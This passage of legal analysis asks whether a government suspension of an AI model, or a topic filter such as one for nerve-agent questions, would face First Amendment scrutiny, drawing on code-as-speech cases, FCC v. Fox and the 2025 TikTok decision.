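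Some courts have accepted that computer code can be speech, but none appears to have struck down an order against an AI model because its output is speech. In the 1990s, a mathematician challenged export controls on his encryption software, and a federal appeals panel agreed that they unlawfully restrained speech. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the controls before the court ruled. Later judges have agreed that code can be speech but have let governments restrict what it does. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

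Judge Lin's ruling against the Pentagon concerned retaliation for Anthropic's own public statements, so she did not have to decide whether the Constitution protects Claude's answers.

If a court treated a suspension as a restriction on speech, it could review the finding of danger much more closely. Adler (2021), in *Super Deference and Heightened Scrutiny*, examines how the usual deference to agency science weakens when constitutional rights require closer review. The government might then have to prove the danger to the judge, much as it would if the law required her approval first. But a connection with speech isn't enough by itself to trigger closer review. In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), a case about swearing on television, the U.S. Supreme Court applied the ordinary *State Farm* test to the regulator's reasoning and left the constitutional question for later.

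The government's best precedent is the Supreme Court's 2025 decision on TikTok. The justices assumed that a law forcing the app's sale or closure affected speech, and unanimously upheld it on national security grounds. But in that case Congress itself had judged the danger after a long investigation, whereas a Secretary could suspend a model overnight without anyone else's agreement.

The objection also complicates the choice of remedy. Suspending a whole model blocks an enormous amount of harmless speech. A filter for nerve agent questions blocks very little, but it restricts speech by subject, which is usually the kind of restriction courts distrust most. Courts would probably still prefer the filter, because the government has a strong reason to stop people from making nerve agents and almost no reason to block harmless requests, such as help with a poem.
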